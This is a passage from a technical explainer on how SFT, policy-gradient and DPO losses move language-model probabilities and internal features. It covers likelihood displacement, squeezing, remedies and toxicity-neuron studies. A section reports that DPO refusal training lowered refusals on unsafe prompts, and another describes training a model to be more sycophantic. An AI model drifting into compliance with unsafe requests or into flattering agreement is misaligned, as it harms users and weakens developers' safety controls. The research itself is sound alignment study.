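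*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that with rewards of 0 or 1 and no clipping, GRPO's gradient is a positively weighted average of the same pairwise differences, right minus wrong. In the group of ten above, C pairs with six As and three Bs, so the average difference is (−2/3, −1/3, +1). Multiplying by the standard deviation of 0.3 gives (−0.2, −0.1, +0.3), as before. GRPO pushes A down more than B because the model produced A more often. DPO uses only the pair in the data set. With C preferred over A in that pair, DPO's push would have been $\frac{\beta}{2}(-1, 0, +1)$.

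### Where each loss would end

The first push and the final destination can be quite different things. For the example they are:

| Loss | Source of responses | Weight of a response | First push on (A, B, C) | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on C | Data set | 1 | (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9) | (0, 0, 1) |
| REINFORCE | Current model | Reward minus baseline | (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09) | (0, 0, 1) |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | Current model, in groups | Normalized reward, or 0 if clipped | (−0.2, −0.1, +0.3) | (0, 0, 1) |
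| Reward with KL penalty, β = 1 | Current model | Reward minus β × log-ratio | (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09) | (0.51, 0.26, 0.23) |
| DPO, C over B | Fixed pairs | ±βσ(−m) | β/2 × (0, −1, +1) | B at 0, the rest open |

SFT and the unpenalized policy gradient both put all the probability on C, SFT because C is the only response in its data and the policy gradient because C is the only response with a reward. If the data set had contained A and C equally often, SFT would have given each a probability of one half. If A had received the same reward as C, any split between them would have been optimal for the policy gradient, and the result would have depended on the starting point and on chance.

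The DPO loss approaches zero whenever B becomes negligible compared with C, whatever happens to A. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose initial probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, where the first is preferred to the second. If training changes these probabilities to 0.2, 0 and 0.8, the DPO loss is zero even though the preferred response has become less probable. The SFT loss would be zero only at 1, 0 and 0.

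If the three logits could move independently, gradient descent on the DPO loss would keep raising C's logit until C had nearly all the probability. In a network, however, the responses share weights, and an update can lower C's probability and still reduce the loss, as long as B's probability falls by a larger factor. This is called likelihood displacement.

This is odd for a loss derived from the KL-regularized objective, whose optimum fixes all three probabilities, but the preference data explain it. Suppose that annotators prefer C to A in 73% of comparisons and C to B in 73%, and are evenly split between A and B. Those are the Bradley–Terry frequencies for a reward of 1 on C, and with $\beta = 1$ the DPO loss has its minimum at 0.51, 0.26 and 0.23. If the comparisons with A are removed, A is no longer constrained. If annotators always choose C over B, the implied difference in reward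 is infinite, so no finite shift away from the reference model minimizes the loss. Real preference sets often have only one pair per prompt and one label per pair, so both problems arise.

*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) concludes from the common form that developers can combine SFT and RL in one loss without intrinsic conflict. This is right algebraically, but the gradients can still oppose each other on a given prompt. For example, if the data set shows A while the reward favours C, SFT's push is (+0.4, −0.3, −0.1) and the policy gradient's is (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09).

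### One step back, to the last hidden state

Carried back through the output head, the push for SFT on C moves the last hidden state $h$ along

$$w_C - \sum_v p_v w_v = 0.9\,w_C - 0.6\,w_A - 0.3\,w_B$$

SFT's vector is the target token's embedding minus the average embedding, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. A policy gradient computes the same difference for each sampled token and multiplies it by the advantage. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) derives the GRPO push on the logits as a scalar times the difference between the sampled token's one-hot vector and the model's probabilities. In the example, the average vectors for REINFORCE and GRPO point in exactly the same direction as SFT's but are one tenth and one third as long.

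For DPO the average embedding cancels, and $h$ moves along

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(w_C - w_B)$$

Suppose a hidden state $h$ has two coordinates, and the embeddings are (−1, 0) for A, (1, 0) for B and (1, 1) for C. The first coordinate separates A from the other two, and the second separates C from the other two. SFT moves $h$ along (1.2, 0.9), so it uses both coordinates. DPO with C preferred over B moves $h$ along (0, 1), because B and C have the same first coordinate and it cancels. With C preferred over A, the direction would be (2, 1). The choice of rejected response therefore determines which differences the gradient can act on. If B and C had almost the same embedding, the C-over-B pair would send hardly any gradient to the layers below, even with a full-sized gradient on the logits.

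For responses of many tokens, this cancellation happens only at the first token where the two responses differ. Before that token, the contexts and tokens are identical, so the terms cancel completely and those predictions contribute nothing to DPO's gradient. After it, each response has its own context and hidden states, so the preferred response gets an SFT-like gradient at every token and the rejected one gets the reverse, both multiplied by $\beta\sigma(-m)$.

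Godey and Artzi's measurements show that part of the gradient never reaches $h$. To test whether this does harm, *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) restricted only the returning gradient and compared the result with an output head of equally low rank in the forward direction. Removing gradient directions that would otherwise have reached $h$ did harm, but substantially less than the low-rank head, which limits what the model can express and raised the loss by about 0.18. All the losses here send gradient back to $h$ by the same path, but they differ in how they change the head's own rows. SFT on C changes the rows for A, B and C, while DPO with C preferred over B leaves A's row unchanged.

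Below $h$, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a series of matrices that depend on the model and the text but not on the loss. So when SFT, REINFORCE and GRPO agree on the direction at $h$, as they do on the example's single prompt, they also agree on the direction of change in every layer below. The policy gradient has no separate way to reach deeper or more general features. Even a reward computed from activations affects the gradient only through the weight $c_i$. On a given response, the form of the loss can make the change larger, smaller or opposite in sign, and a contrastive loss can subtract the change for another response. Any other differences between losses come from how they distribute their weights over a batch and from which responses are in the batch.

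The formulas alone don't determine which layers will change most. The matrices between $h$ and the lower layers may amplify one direction at $h$ and shrink another almost to zero, so a small difference between two losses at $h$ can grow large in the lower layers or vanish. A gradient at a layer also doesn't determine whether training will erase a feature, shift it or bypass it, since many changes to the weights lower the same loss. The agreement between SFT and the policy gradients lasts for only one step. After that step, an SFT model has moved ten times as far on this prompt as a REINFORCE model with the same learning rate. The REINFORCE model then samples from its updated probabilities, while the SFT data set still contains the same C.

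## Why can a preference loss make the preferred answer less likely?

DPO's loss falls whenever the probability of the rejected response shrinks by a larger factor than that of the preferred one. Take two responses that each have a probability of 0.10 under the reference model, and let $\beta = 1$. The loss starts at ln 2, or 0.69. If training lowers the preferred response to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.005, the loss drops to 0.095. The loss would be the same if the preferred response rose to 0.20 and the rejected one fell to 0.02, so it doesn't favour raising the preferred response over lowering it.

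In the first outcome, the pair's total probability falls from 0.20 to 0.055, and the lost 0.145 goes to responses that no annotator compared. More generally, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the DPO loss stays the same if we multiply the probabilities of all of a prompt's responses in the data by one factor and distribute the remaining probability over other responses in any way.

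Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one (paraphrases of it, for example) and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Some decline in the likelihood of preferred responses is normal, and a small average fall is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. Developers often run SFT on the preferred responses before DPO, so the reference model already writes text much like them. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the log-ratio equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is never positive, so any change to the model's distribution lowers the average from zero. Preferred responses can still become more likely if the rest of the reference model's output becomes less likely, so the argument recounted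 in *MaPPO* (2025), that this identity means DPO inevitably makes the preferred response less likely, is too strong.

### One prompt and one token are enough

Earlier work had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on long responses or on the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications. Their models read a statement and answered with a single token whether they agreed with it. After a round of SFT, the researchers ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens, and repeated this for ten prompts. Some of the average results:

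| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and a variant of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |

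These are the largest falls at any point in training, so the preferred token's probability may have recovered somewhat later. The third row is harmless because the tokens that gained probability differ from the preferred token only in capitalization or a leading space. In the other rows, tokens with the opposite meaning gained probability too.

A preference loss can make the preferred answer less likely because of how the output embeddings are arranged. For a one-token pair, DPO moves the last hidden state along the difference between the two embeddings, $w_{\text{No}} - w_{\text{Never}}$. Let the embeddings be (−1, 1) for No, (−2, 1) for Never and (1, 0) for Yes, so that the first coordinate runs from denial to assent. The difference is then (1, 0), which points towards Yes because becoming less emphatically negative means moving in the same direction as becoming more positive.

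A step of size $\eta$ along it changes the logits by $-\eta$ for No, $-2\eta$ for Never and $+\eta$ for Yes. If the three tokens start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, No loses about $0.13\eta$, Never loses $0.06\eta$ and Yes gains $0.19\eta$. The DPO loss still falls, because Never's logit drops further than No's.

Training also changes the output head, which counteracts displacement by moving No's embedding towards the hidden state and Never's away from it. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that if only the head trains and the model starts out undecided among several tokens, the preferred token always becomes more likely. So displacement on a single token depends on whether the hidden state can move and which other tokens' embeddings lie in the direction it moves.

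### Similar responses have similar gradients

For responses of any length, write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the preferred and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. Yuan and colleagues show that a small DPO step changes the log-probabilities by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \approx c\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \approx c\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

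where $c$ is the learning rate times $\beta\sigma(-m)$. The dot product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is large when the same changes to the weights would raise both responses. With $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$, it is 2, while the squared lengths are 1 and 5. The preferred log-probability changes by $-c$ and the rejected one by $-3c$. The gap always grows, since its change is $c\,\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$. If the preferred gradient were the longer one, both responses could rise instead, but Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected gradient was often longer.

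*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) restates the result for probabilities instead of log-probabilities, which multiplies each change by the response's current probability. Gradient similarity then determines whether the probability rises or falls, and the current probability affects how much. The paper also claims that the preferred response's probability can never fall by more than the rejected one's. This is wrong when the gradients are similar. In the No and Never example, the preferred response, No, lost twice as much probability as Never. The rejected response always loses more relative to its current probability, but not always in absolute terms.

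Two responses with opposite labels can have similar gradients, mostly because they share so much text. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the correct one gained probability. When both continued with "sentiment", the correct response lost probability, and a longer shared ending made the drop larger.

A preference loss can make the preferred answer less likely by lowering the probability of words that both answers share. Suppose the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after the right label and 0.8 after the wrong one. The loss then pushes the word's logit up by 0.1 in the preferred response and down by 0.2 in the rejected response. Because the two contexts are nearly identical, both pushes act on nearly the same weights, and the larger downward push lowers the logit in both responses.

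Computing full gradients for every pair is expensive, so Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper measure, the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the last-layer hidden states from which the model predicts the preferred response's tokens, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected response. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

This score is the bracketed expression in the formula for the preferred response, with its sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients, so a higher score should mean a larger fall in that response's likelihood. The derivation is approximate because it treats each hidden state as a free parameter and replaces a set of coefficients, which were mostly positive in the models tested, with ones.

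Even so, CHES predicted displacement well. The researchers ranked the pairs in two preference data sets by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. On the UltraFeedback data set, the order of the groups by CHES was the same as their order by displacement, and the preferred responses in the lowest group became more likely. Neither edit distance (how many changes turn one text into the other) nor the similarity of the two responses' final hidden states predicted displacement. However, CHES partly reflects length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the dot products between hidden states of the two responses were positive, so a longer rejected response almost always raises the score.

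### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same group then tried a realistic task. They took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses per prompt. They used a judge model to label each response as a refusal or not, preferred refusals, and broke ties with a reward model. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

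The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The training didn't reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between helpfulness and safety doesn't explain these drops.

Both models already refused most of the time, and in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. DPO therefore mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring No over Never. Both refusals lost probability, and some of it went to compliant answers. Training only on pairs of two refusals also reduced refusals. Training only on pairs of two compliant answers did too, which is less surprising because the preferred response was compliant.

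Displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary use. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction following. Displacement is worse in refusal training because almost every alternative to a refusal is a response the developers want to prevent.

### Squeezing probability onto the favourites

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that the lost probability can also go to whatever output was already most likely under the model. They call this the *squeezing effect*, and it follows from the softmax function.

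In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A step that pushes down only B changes their logits by $+0.6\eta$, $-0.7\eta$ and $+0.1\eta$. A gains $0.26\eta$ of probability, almost exactly what B loses, and C loses a little even though its own logit rose. C loses more when B is rare. If the probabilities are 0.85, 0.01 and 0.14, another such step raises A's probability by $0.10\eta$, of which $0.083\eta$ comes from C. Because B has little probability left to lose, pushing it down mainly moves probability from C to A.

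SFT slows down as its target becomes more probable, but the downward push on B's logit is $1-p_B$, which grows as B becomes less probable. DPO's factor $\sigma(-m)$ eventually weakens this push, but with the common setting $\beta = 0.1$, $m$ reaches 2 only after the ratio of the two responses' probabilities has grown by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million.

When each response is a single token, the upward push on the preferred response cancels the push on A's logit. In longer responses, nothing cancels the push on A's logit after the first token where the two responses differ, and the downward push on the rejected response also affects the preferred response through shared weights.

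To test this, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probability of many other responses to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, every response they tracked became less likely, and paraphrases of the preferred response fell faster than the response itself. The probability went to the model's top choice for each token. At each position in the preferred response, the researchers recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token, and the total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred response only from −130 to −90. These top tokens don't form a response that the model would write, so the measurement shows that predictions became sharper, not that answers became worse. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the sharpening explains why some models repeat phrases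 after DPO, which is plausible, but the measurement doesn't establish it.

Squeezing can't fully explain why the preferred answer becomes less likely. In Razin and colleagues' one-token runs, the preferred token was usually the most likely one already, with a probability of 0.85 or more in several cases, so squeezing should have raised its probability. Ren and Sutherland's proof covers a classifier with fixed inputs, where the hidden state can't change. The two accounts describe different effects, and which one dominates probably depends on whether the rejected response is unlikely or merely similar to the preferred one.

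Jian and colleagues' test on the question "11 × 12 = ?" is closer to the squeezing case. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on five correct and five incorrect answers but left out the model's most likely answer, which wasn't a preferred one. The five correct answers became more likely and the five incorrect ones less likely, as intended, but the omitted answer also became more likely. The test illustrates the effect on one arithmetic question but doesn't show how common it is.

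Later work has mostly refined the squeezing account. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to errors that grow fastest along directions where the loss has high curvature. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) turns Ren and Sutherland's measurements into an evaluation protocol. The protocol scores paraphrased and reformatted versions of both responses before and after training, since reporting only the gap between the responses would miss displacement.

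### Spillover between pairs

Displacement can also come from training on other prompts. Kim and colleagues took 64 prompts and wrote four responses to each: a preferred one, a rejected one, a close rewording of the preferred one and an unrelated one. After one gradient step on a single pair, the preferred response and its rewording became more likely, the rejected response became less likely, and the likelihood of the unrelated one barely changed. After one step on all 64 pairs together, many of the preferred responses became less likely.

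Kim and colleagues attribute this to *semantic spillover*, in which lowering the probability of a rejected response to one prompt also lowers the probability of similar text that annotators preferred for another prompt. Their theorem states that a training step raises a response's probability if the response wins more of its comparisons than the current model predicts. A preferred response that appears in only one pair has won 100% of its comparisons, while an untrained DPO model predicts 50%, so its probability should rise. But the theorem leaves out the effect of one response's gradient on another's probability, and in the batch that effect was large enough to reverse the result.

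### What the remedies do to the gradient

Let $d_w$ and $d_l$ be the weights on the preferred and rejected gradients, which DPO keeps equal. If $g_w \cdot g_l$ is positive, the preferred response rises and the rejected one falls when

$$\frac{g_w\cdot g_l}{\lVert g_w\rVert^2} \;<\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;<\; \frac{\lVert g_l\rVert^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}$$

Suppose the log-probability gradients are (1, 0) for the preferred response and (2, 1) for the rejected one. A small training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely only if the weight on the preferred gradient is between 2 and 2.5 times the weight on the rejected gradient. DPO weights the two gradients equally, so the preferred response becomes less likely.

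The most common remedy is to add an SFT term on the preferred response, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to $d_w$. With $\beta = 0.1$, both of DPO's weights start at 0.05, so in the example $\lambda$ must be between 0.05 and 0.075. With a smaller value, the preferred response still becomes less likely, and with a larger one, the rejected response becomes more likely too. DPO's weights shrink as the gap widens while $\lambda$ stays the same, so a value that works at the start may later make the rejected response more likely, which is a serious problem when that response is dangerous.

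There is good evidence that an SFT term protects the preferred response. Yuan and colleagues compared many preference losses by training Mistral 7B on a data set of Reddit summaries. Plain DPO made both responses less likely, while four losses with an explicit term for the preferred response made it more likely. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals.

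Yuan and colleagues also suggest setting the ratio directly to $\lVert g_l\rVert / \lVert g_w\rVert$, which is 2.24 in the example and always lies inside the range, though the range narrows to zero width as the two gradients become parallel. Measuring gradient lengths for every pair adds computation, so other methods use simpler rules. *MaPPO* weakens the downward push on the rejected response. A loss in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) makes each response's weight depend only on that response, so the push on a rejected response fades once it has become unlikely, however likely the preferred one is. A weaker downward push also leaves more of the rejected behaviour in place.

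Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty instead. They prove that DPO's loss also follows from a problem that penalizes drift only on the responses in the data. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, both responses in a pair have at most $1/e$, or 37%, of their reference probabilities at that problem's optimum. Their alternative, SquaredPO, divides $\beta$ by each response's current probability relative to the reference. In the opening example, where the two responses' probabilities had fallen to a half and a twentieth of their starting values, $m$ would be about $58\beta$ instead of $2.3\beta$, so training would have nearly stopped before getting that far. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they report less displacement than under DPO and competitive performance.

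Filtering leaves the loss unchanged and removes the pairs whose gradients are too similar. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, and this raised refusals more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusals fell again. Scoring the pairs takes little compute, but discarding at least 85% of them is a serious drawback, particularly for developers who want a model to learn fine distinctions between two good answers. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs in a staged curriculum and reports better alignment scores than DPO with an SFT term on UltraFeedback. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses ambiguous pairs only to judge whether a small random change to the weights helps.

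On-policy sampling addresses the squeezing effect but can make the similarity problem worse. It helps with squeezing because pushing down a likely response, such as one the model has just sampled, spreads its probability widely. In the three-response example, pushing down A raises both B and C. But two samples from one model tend to resemble each other, which makes their gradients similar. The refusal pairs that did so much harm were on-policy. When Razin and colleagues instead used responses from a range of other models, the preferred responses gained probability and refusals didn't fall.

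Kim and colleagues replaced only the preferred responses, choosing the best of 16 samples from the current model and the original response. After two rounds, the model beat ordinary DPO in 58.6% of comparisons scored by a reward model. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 0.76 to 0.69 in the second round. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether displacement decreased.

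Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both responses before DPO, so that the rejected one is no longer unlikely when DPO starts to push it down. In their tests, this made the probability of other responses fall more slowly. Before DPO, the resulting model won only 47% of comparisons with the standard recipe, but after four epochs of DPO it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. However, the model first learns to produce the rejected responses, and few developers would accept that if those responses contain instructions for something dangerous.

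## Does a preference loss rewrite internal features or reuse them?

DPO can make toxic replies less likely by changing how a model represents toxicity, or by changing only how the model uses that representation. Studies of DPO-trained models have mostly found the second, and some researchers conclude that preference training is shallow. But most of these studies didn't include an SFT model for comparison, so they can't show that the preference loss is responsible.

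### The toxicity studies of 2024

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium and Llama 2 7B with DPO to avoid toxic text, then looked for the change in the feed-forward blocks. Each of these blocks contains thousands of neurons. A neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how strongly it responds to the residual stream $x$, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the stream in proportion to that response:

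$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x)$$

The activation function $g$ is close to zero for negative inputs, so a neuron is nearly inactive unless $x$ points along its key vector. Llama 2 also multiplies each response by a second factor, the gate. To find the neurons that promote toxicity, the researchers trained a linear probe on about half a million labelled comments and chose the 128 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to the probe's direction. Many of these value vectors gave high scores to swear words and insults when passed through the output head.

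DPO lowered GPT-2's toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.45 to 0.21, yet every set of parameters, including the toxic value vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original values. Many small changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the residual stream, the input to the toxic neurons, away from those neurons' key vectors. In Llama 2, the gates reduced the toxic neurons' activations.

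GPT-2's offset shows how tiny weight changes can have a large effect. The offset came mostly from neurons that were inactive on these prompts, and an inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation rather than zero. Suppose 4,000 of them have an activation of −0.1 and training moves each value vector by −0.01 along some direction. Each neuron then adds (−0.1) × (−0.01) = 0.001 along that direction, and together they add 4. If a toxic neuron's key vector has length 1 and points the opposite way, this offset lowers the neuron's input from, say, 3 to −1, which turns it off.

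The change could be reversed because the toxic neurons remained intact. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text without removing it.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) used *activation patching* to measure how much of the improvement comes from turning these neurons down. They ran the original model but set chosen neurons to their average activation after DPO. Patching the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, 3.1% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. Most of the reduction must therefore come from elsewhere.

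Yang and colleagues found that DPO's reduction in toxicity was spread across the whole network. Between 52 and 58% of neurons contributed less along the toxicity direction after DPO, while the rest contributed more. They divided the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether their value vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma.

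The division into four groups is a limited finding, because two yes-or-no questions always divide neurons into four groups, and together these groups contain every neuron whose contribution fell. In Llama, each group held about a quarter of them, as one would expect if the two answers were unrelated. The experiment does show that the change is spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons and that their value vectors stay almost the same (again with a cosine of 0.99), so the model reuses its existing neurons with slightly different activations.

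The reduction was also larger in later layers. Yang and colleagues caution that this may be partly because they fitted their probe to the final layer.

Neither study shows whether SFT would have done the same. Lee and colleagues suggest that KL regularization explains why the changes were small and widely spread, since earlier work on ordinary fine-tuning had found changes concentrated in late layers. This is possible, but the reference model affects DPO's gradient only through $\sigma(-m)$, which scales each pair's contribution without changing its direction. A low learning rate or a short run would also keep every weight close to its starting value, whatever the loss. Yang and colleagues expect to find similar neuron groups after SFT or reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they didn't test this.

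### The claim that DPO adds one vector

Even if the change involves most of a model's neurons, the hidden states may change in a simple way, because thousands of neurons can each add a little along the same direction. In GPT-2, Lee and colleagues saw the residual stream at layer 19 shift by a fairly consistent amount from prompt to prompt. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) builds a general theory on this idea, proposing that DPO changes a model's behavior by adding roughly the same steering vector to every hidden state, without changing what the model "believes".

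Their derivation starts from the difference between the log-probabilities of two single tokens, $y_+$ and $y_-$:

$$\log\pi(y_+ \mid x) - \log\pi(y_- \mid x) = (w_+ - w_-)\cdot h(x)$$

DPO raises this difference, so its gradient on $h$ points along $w_+ - w_-$ for every prompt. Raina and colleagues infer that training moves all hidden states in approximately one direction $d$:

$$h_{\text{DPO}}(x) \approx h_0(x) + \alpha\, d$$

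For the main experiments, they trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on two public sets of assistant conversations, OASST1 and Anthropic's HH, with $\beta = 1$ and the token embeddings frozen. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the original model's final-layer hidden state from the DPO model's, then averaged these differences across prompts to get an empirical steering vector. The individual differences were nearly parallel to this vector. Their cosine similarities with it were in the high 0.9s according to the text, and the histogram peaks between 0.92 and 0.96.

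When the shifts are collected in a matrix, its singular values measure how much of the total change lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first, so the matrix was close to rank one. This concentration was strongest in the upper layers, from about layer 22 to 30.

Adding a moderate amount of the preference vector to the original model's hidden states improved alignment scores and reduced toxicity, while larger amounts made the text drift away from the reference answers. Subtracting the vector from the DPO model's hidden states returned its scores to near the original model's.

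### Testing the steering-vector account

The identity in the derivation is correct, but it holds for any model that turns hidden states into probabilities with a softmax, including one that nobody has fine-tuned. SFT's gradient on the last hidden state is also a combination of output embeddings. If being linear in the last hidden state made a loss shallow, every loss computed from a language model's token probabilities would be shallow.

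The one real difference is that, for a fixed pair of tokens, DPO's gradient direction is the same at every hidden state, whereas SFT's changes with the model's probabilities. Raina and colleagues illustrate this by computing DPO's gradient at a grid of points around a hidden state, and the gradients all point in essentially the same direction. But the formula guarantees this for any fixed pair, so the grid adds no evidence about what training does to the model.

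Real preference data contain many pairs, and the embedding difference varies between them. In the earlier example with two coordinates, preferring C to B gives the direction (0, 1), and preferring C to A gives (2, 1). Their average is (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.95 with the second direction but only 0.71 with the first. A common direction appears only if most pairs require a similar change. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) makes the same objection and adds that, for responses of several tokens, the identity holds exactly only at the position where the two responses first diverge.

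The theory also treats two different vectors as one. The derivation concerns the difference between two output embeddings, while the measured cosines compare each shift with the average shift of the hidden states. These needn't point the same way, because training moves hidden states only through the weights. The effect of a step on prompt $x$ on the hidden state of another prompt $x'$ is approximately

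$$\Delta h(x') \propto J(x')\,J(x)^\top (w_+ - w_-)$$

where $J$ records how the hidden state responds to each weight. The matrix product can turn the vector a long way. Raina and colleagues report that hidden states moved further along the embedding difference after DPO, which is what the loss rewards, but this doesn't make it the main direction of the shift.

The high cosines still need an explanation. One possible explanation is that the training turned a pretrained model into an assistant. It probably made the same kinds of opening words more likely on nearly every prompt, and any loss that teaches a common style would produce a common shift. The study didn't run SFT on the preferred responses and measure the same cosines as a control, so we don't know whether its central result distinguishes DPO from imitation.

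Different prompts may still have changed in different ways, despite these high cosines. At 0.92 to 0.96, between 8 and 15% of a shift's squared length lies outside the common direction. Every singular value after the first is less than a tenth of it, so each of the other directions holds no more than about 1% as much squared length as the main one. If the shifts have similar lengths, the remainder must be spread over at least nine other directions. These may well include changes specific to a prompt, such as a correction to a fact.

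The steering experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because it acts on the last hidden state. Two models with the same output head can differ in their next-token predictions only through that state. If training shifts that state almost identically on every prompt, subtracting the average shift must roughly restore the original states and behaviour, even if training reorganized every layer below.

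As a baseline, not as a test of this theory, Yang and colleagues subtracted the toxicity probe's direction from the last layer's residual stream in their four original models. Their scores imply that this achieved 94% of DPO's toxicity reduction in Gemma, 70% in GPT-2, 63% in Llama and 50% in Mistral. Subtracting one direction can therefore achieve much of DPO's reduction, but it fell well short in three of the four models. Shifting the states in the direction that DPO actually moved them might have worked better than using the probe's direction.

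The DPO loss can also produce shifts that depend on the context. Jafari and colleagues froze a model's weights and used the standard DPO loss to train low-rank matrices added to its attention layers. The learned change $AB^\top$ is fixed, but it moves an activation $z$ by $zAB^\top$, so the shift depends on the input. The training data pooled preference pairs for many concepts, and the trained model could write in different languages or express different personality traits on request. At the last layer, a shift towards German words on one prompt can't be the same vector as a shift towards French words on another.

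Jafari and colleagues also compared the average shift for each concept with the direction that a standard linear steering method finds for it, and the agreement varied between concepts. They note that a low cosine with that direction doesn't rule out some other fixed direction for the concept. But their results show that the form of the loss doesn't limit DPO to one steering vector. Raina and colleagues probably found a single vector because the change their data required was much the same on most prompts.

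### Rewriting or reweighting?

Unlike the other studies, Wang and colleagues compare DPO with SFT. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to be more repetitive, less repetitive, more sycophantic (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) or less sycophantic. For each of these four goals, they ran SFT, DPO from the base model, and DPO after SFT.

Each repetition pair contained a response that fell into a loop and a repaired version in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote a new continuation from the start of the loop. The sycophancy data consisted of 3,480 public preference pairs. SFT trained the model to imitate one response from each pair, and DPO trained it to prefer that response to the other.

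To find the behaviour's subspace, Wang and colleagues used a sparse classifier to select the feed-forward neurons whose activations best distinguished text with the behaviour from text without it. They then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which those activations varied. Amplifying this subspace increased repetition in all 23 models in which they tried it, so it has some causal role. They repeated the analysis on each fine-tuned model and measured the overlap and principal angles between its subspace and the base model's.

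After DPO from the base model, the mean overlap was 0.939 and the mean angle 7.6°. After SFT they were 0.745 and 25.1°. DPO after SFT didn't return the subspace to the base geometry but moved it further away. The results for each goal were:

| Goal | Angle: SFT | Angle: DPO | Angle: SFT, then DPO | Probability: SFT | Probability: DPO | Probability: SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More repetition | 27.8° | 3.6° | 36.1° | 0.968 | 0.918 | 0.967 |
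| Less repetition | 25.8° | 7.2° | 35.2° | 0.920 | 0.885 | 0.596 |
| More sycophancy | 24.7° | 10.1° | 29.0° | 0.886 | 0.370 | 0.851 |
| Less sycophancy | 22.0° | 9.7° | 30.9° | 0.442 | 0.342 | 0.389 |

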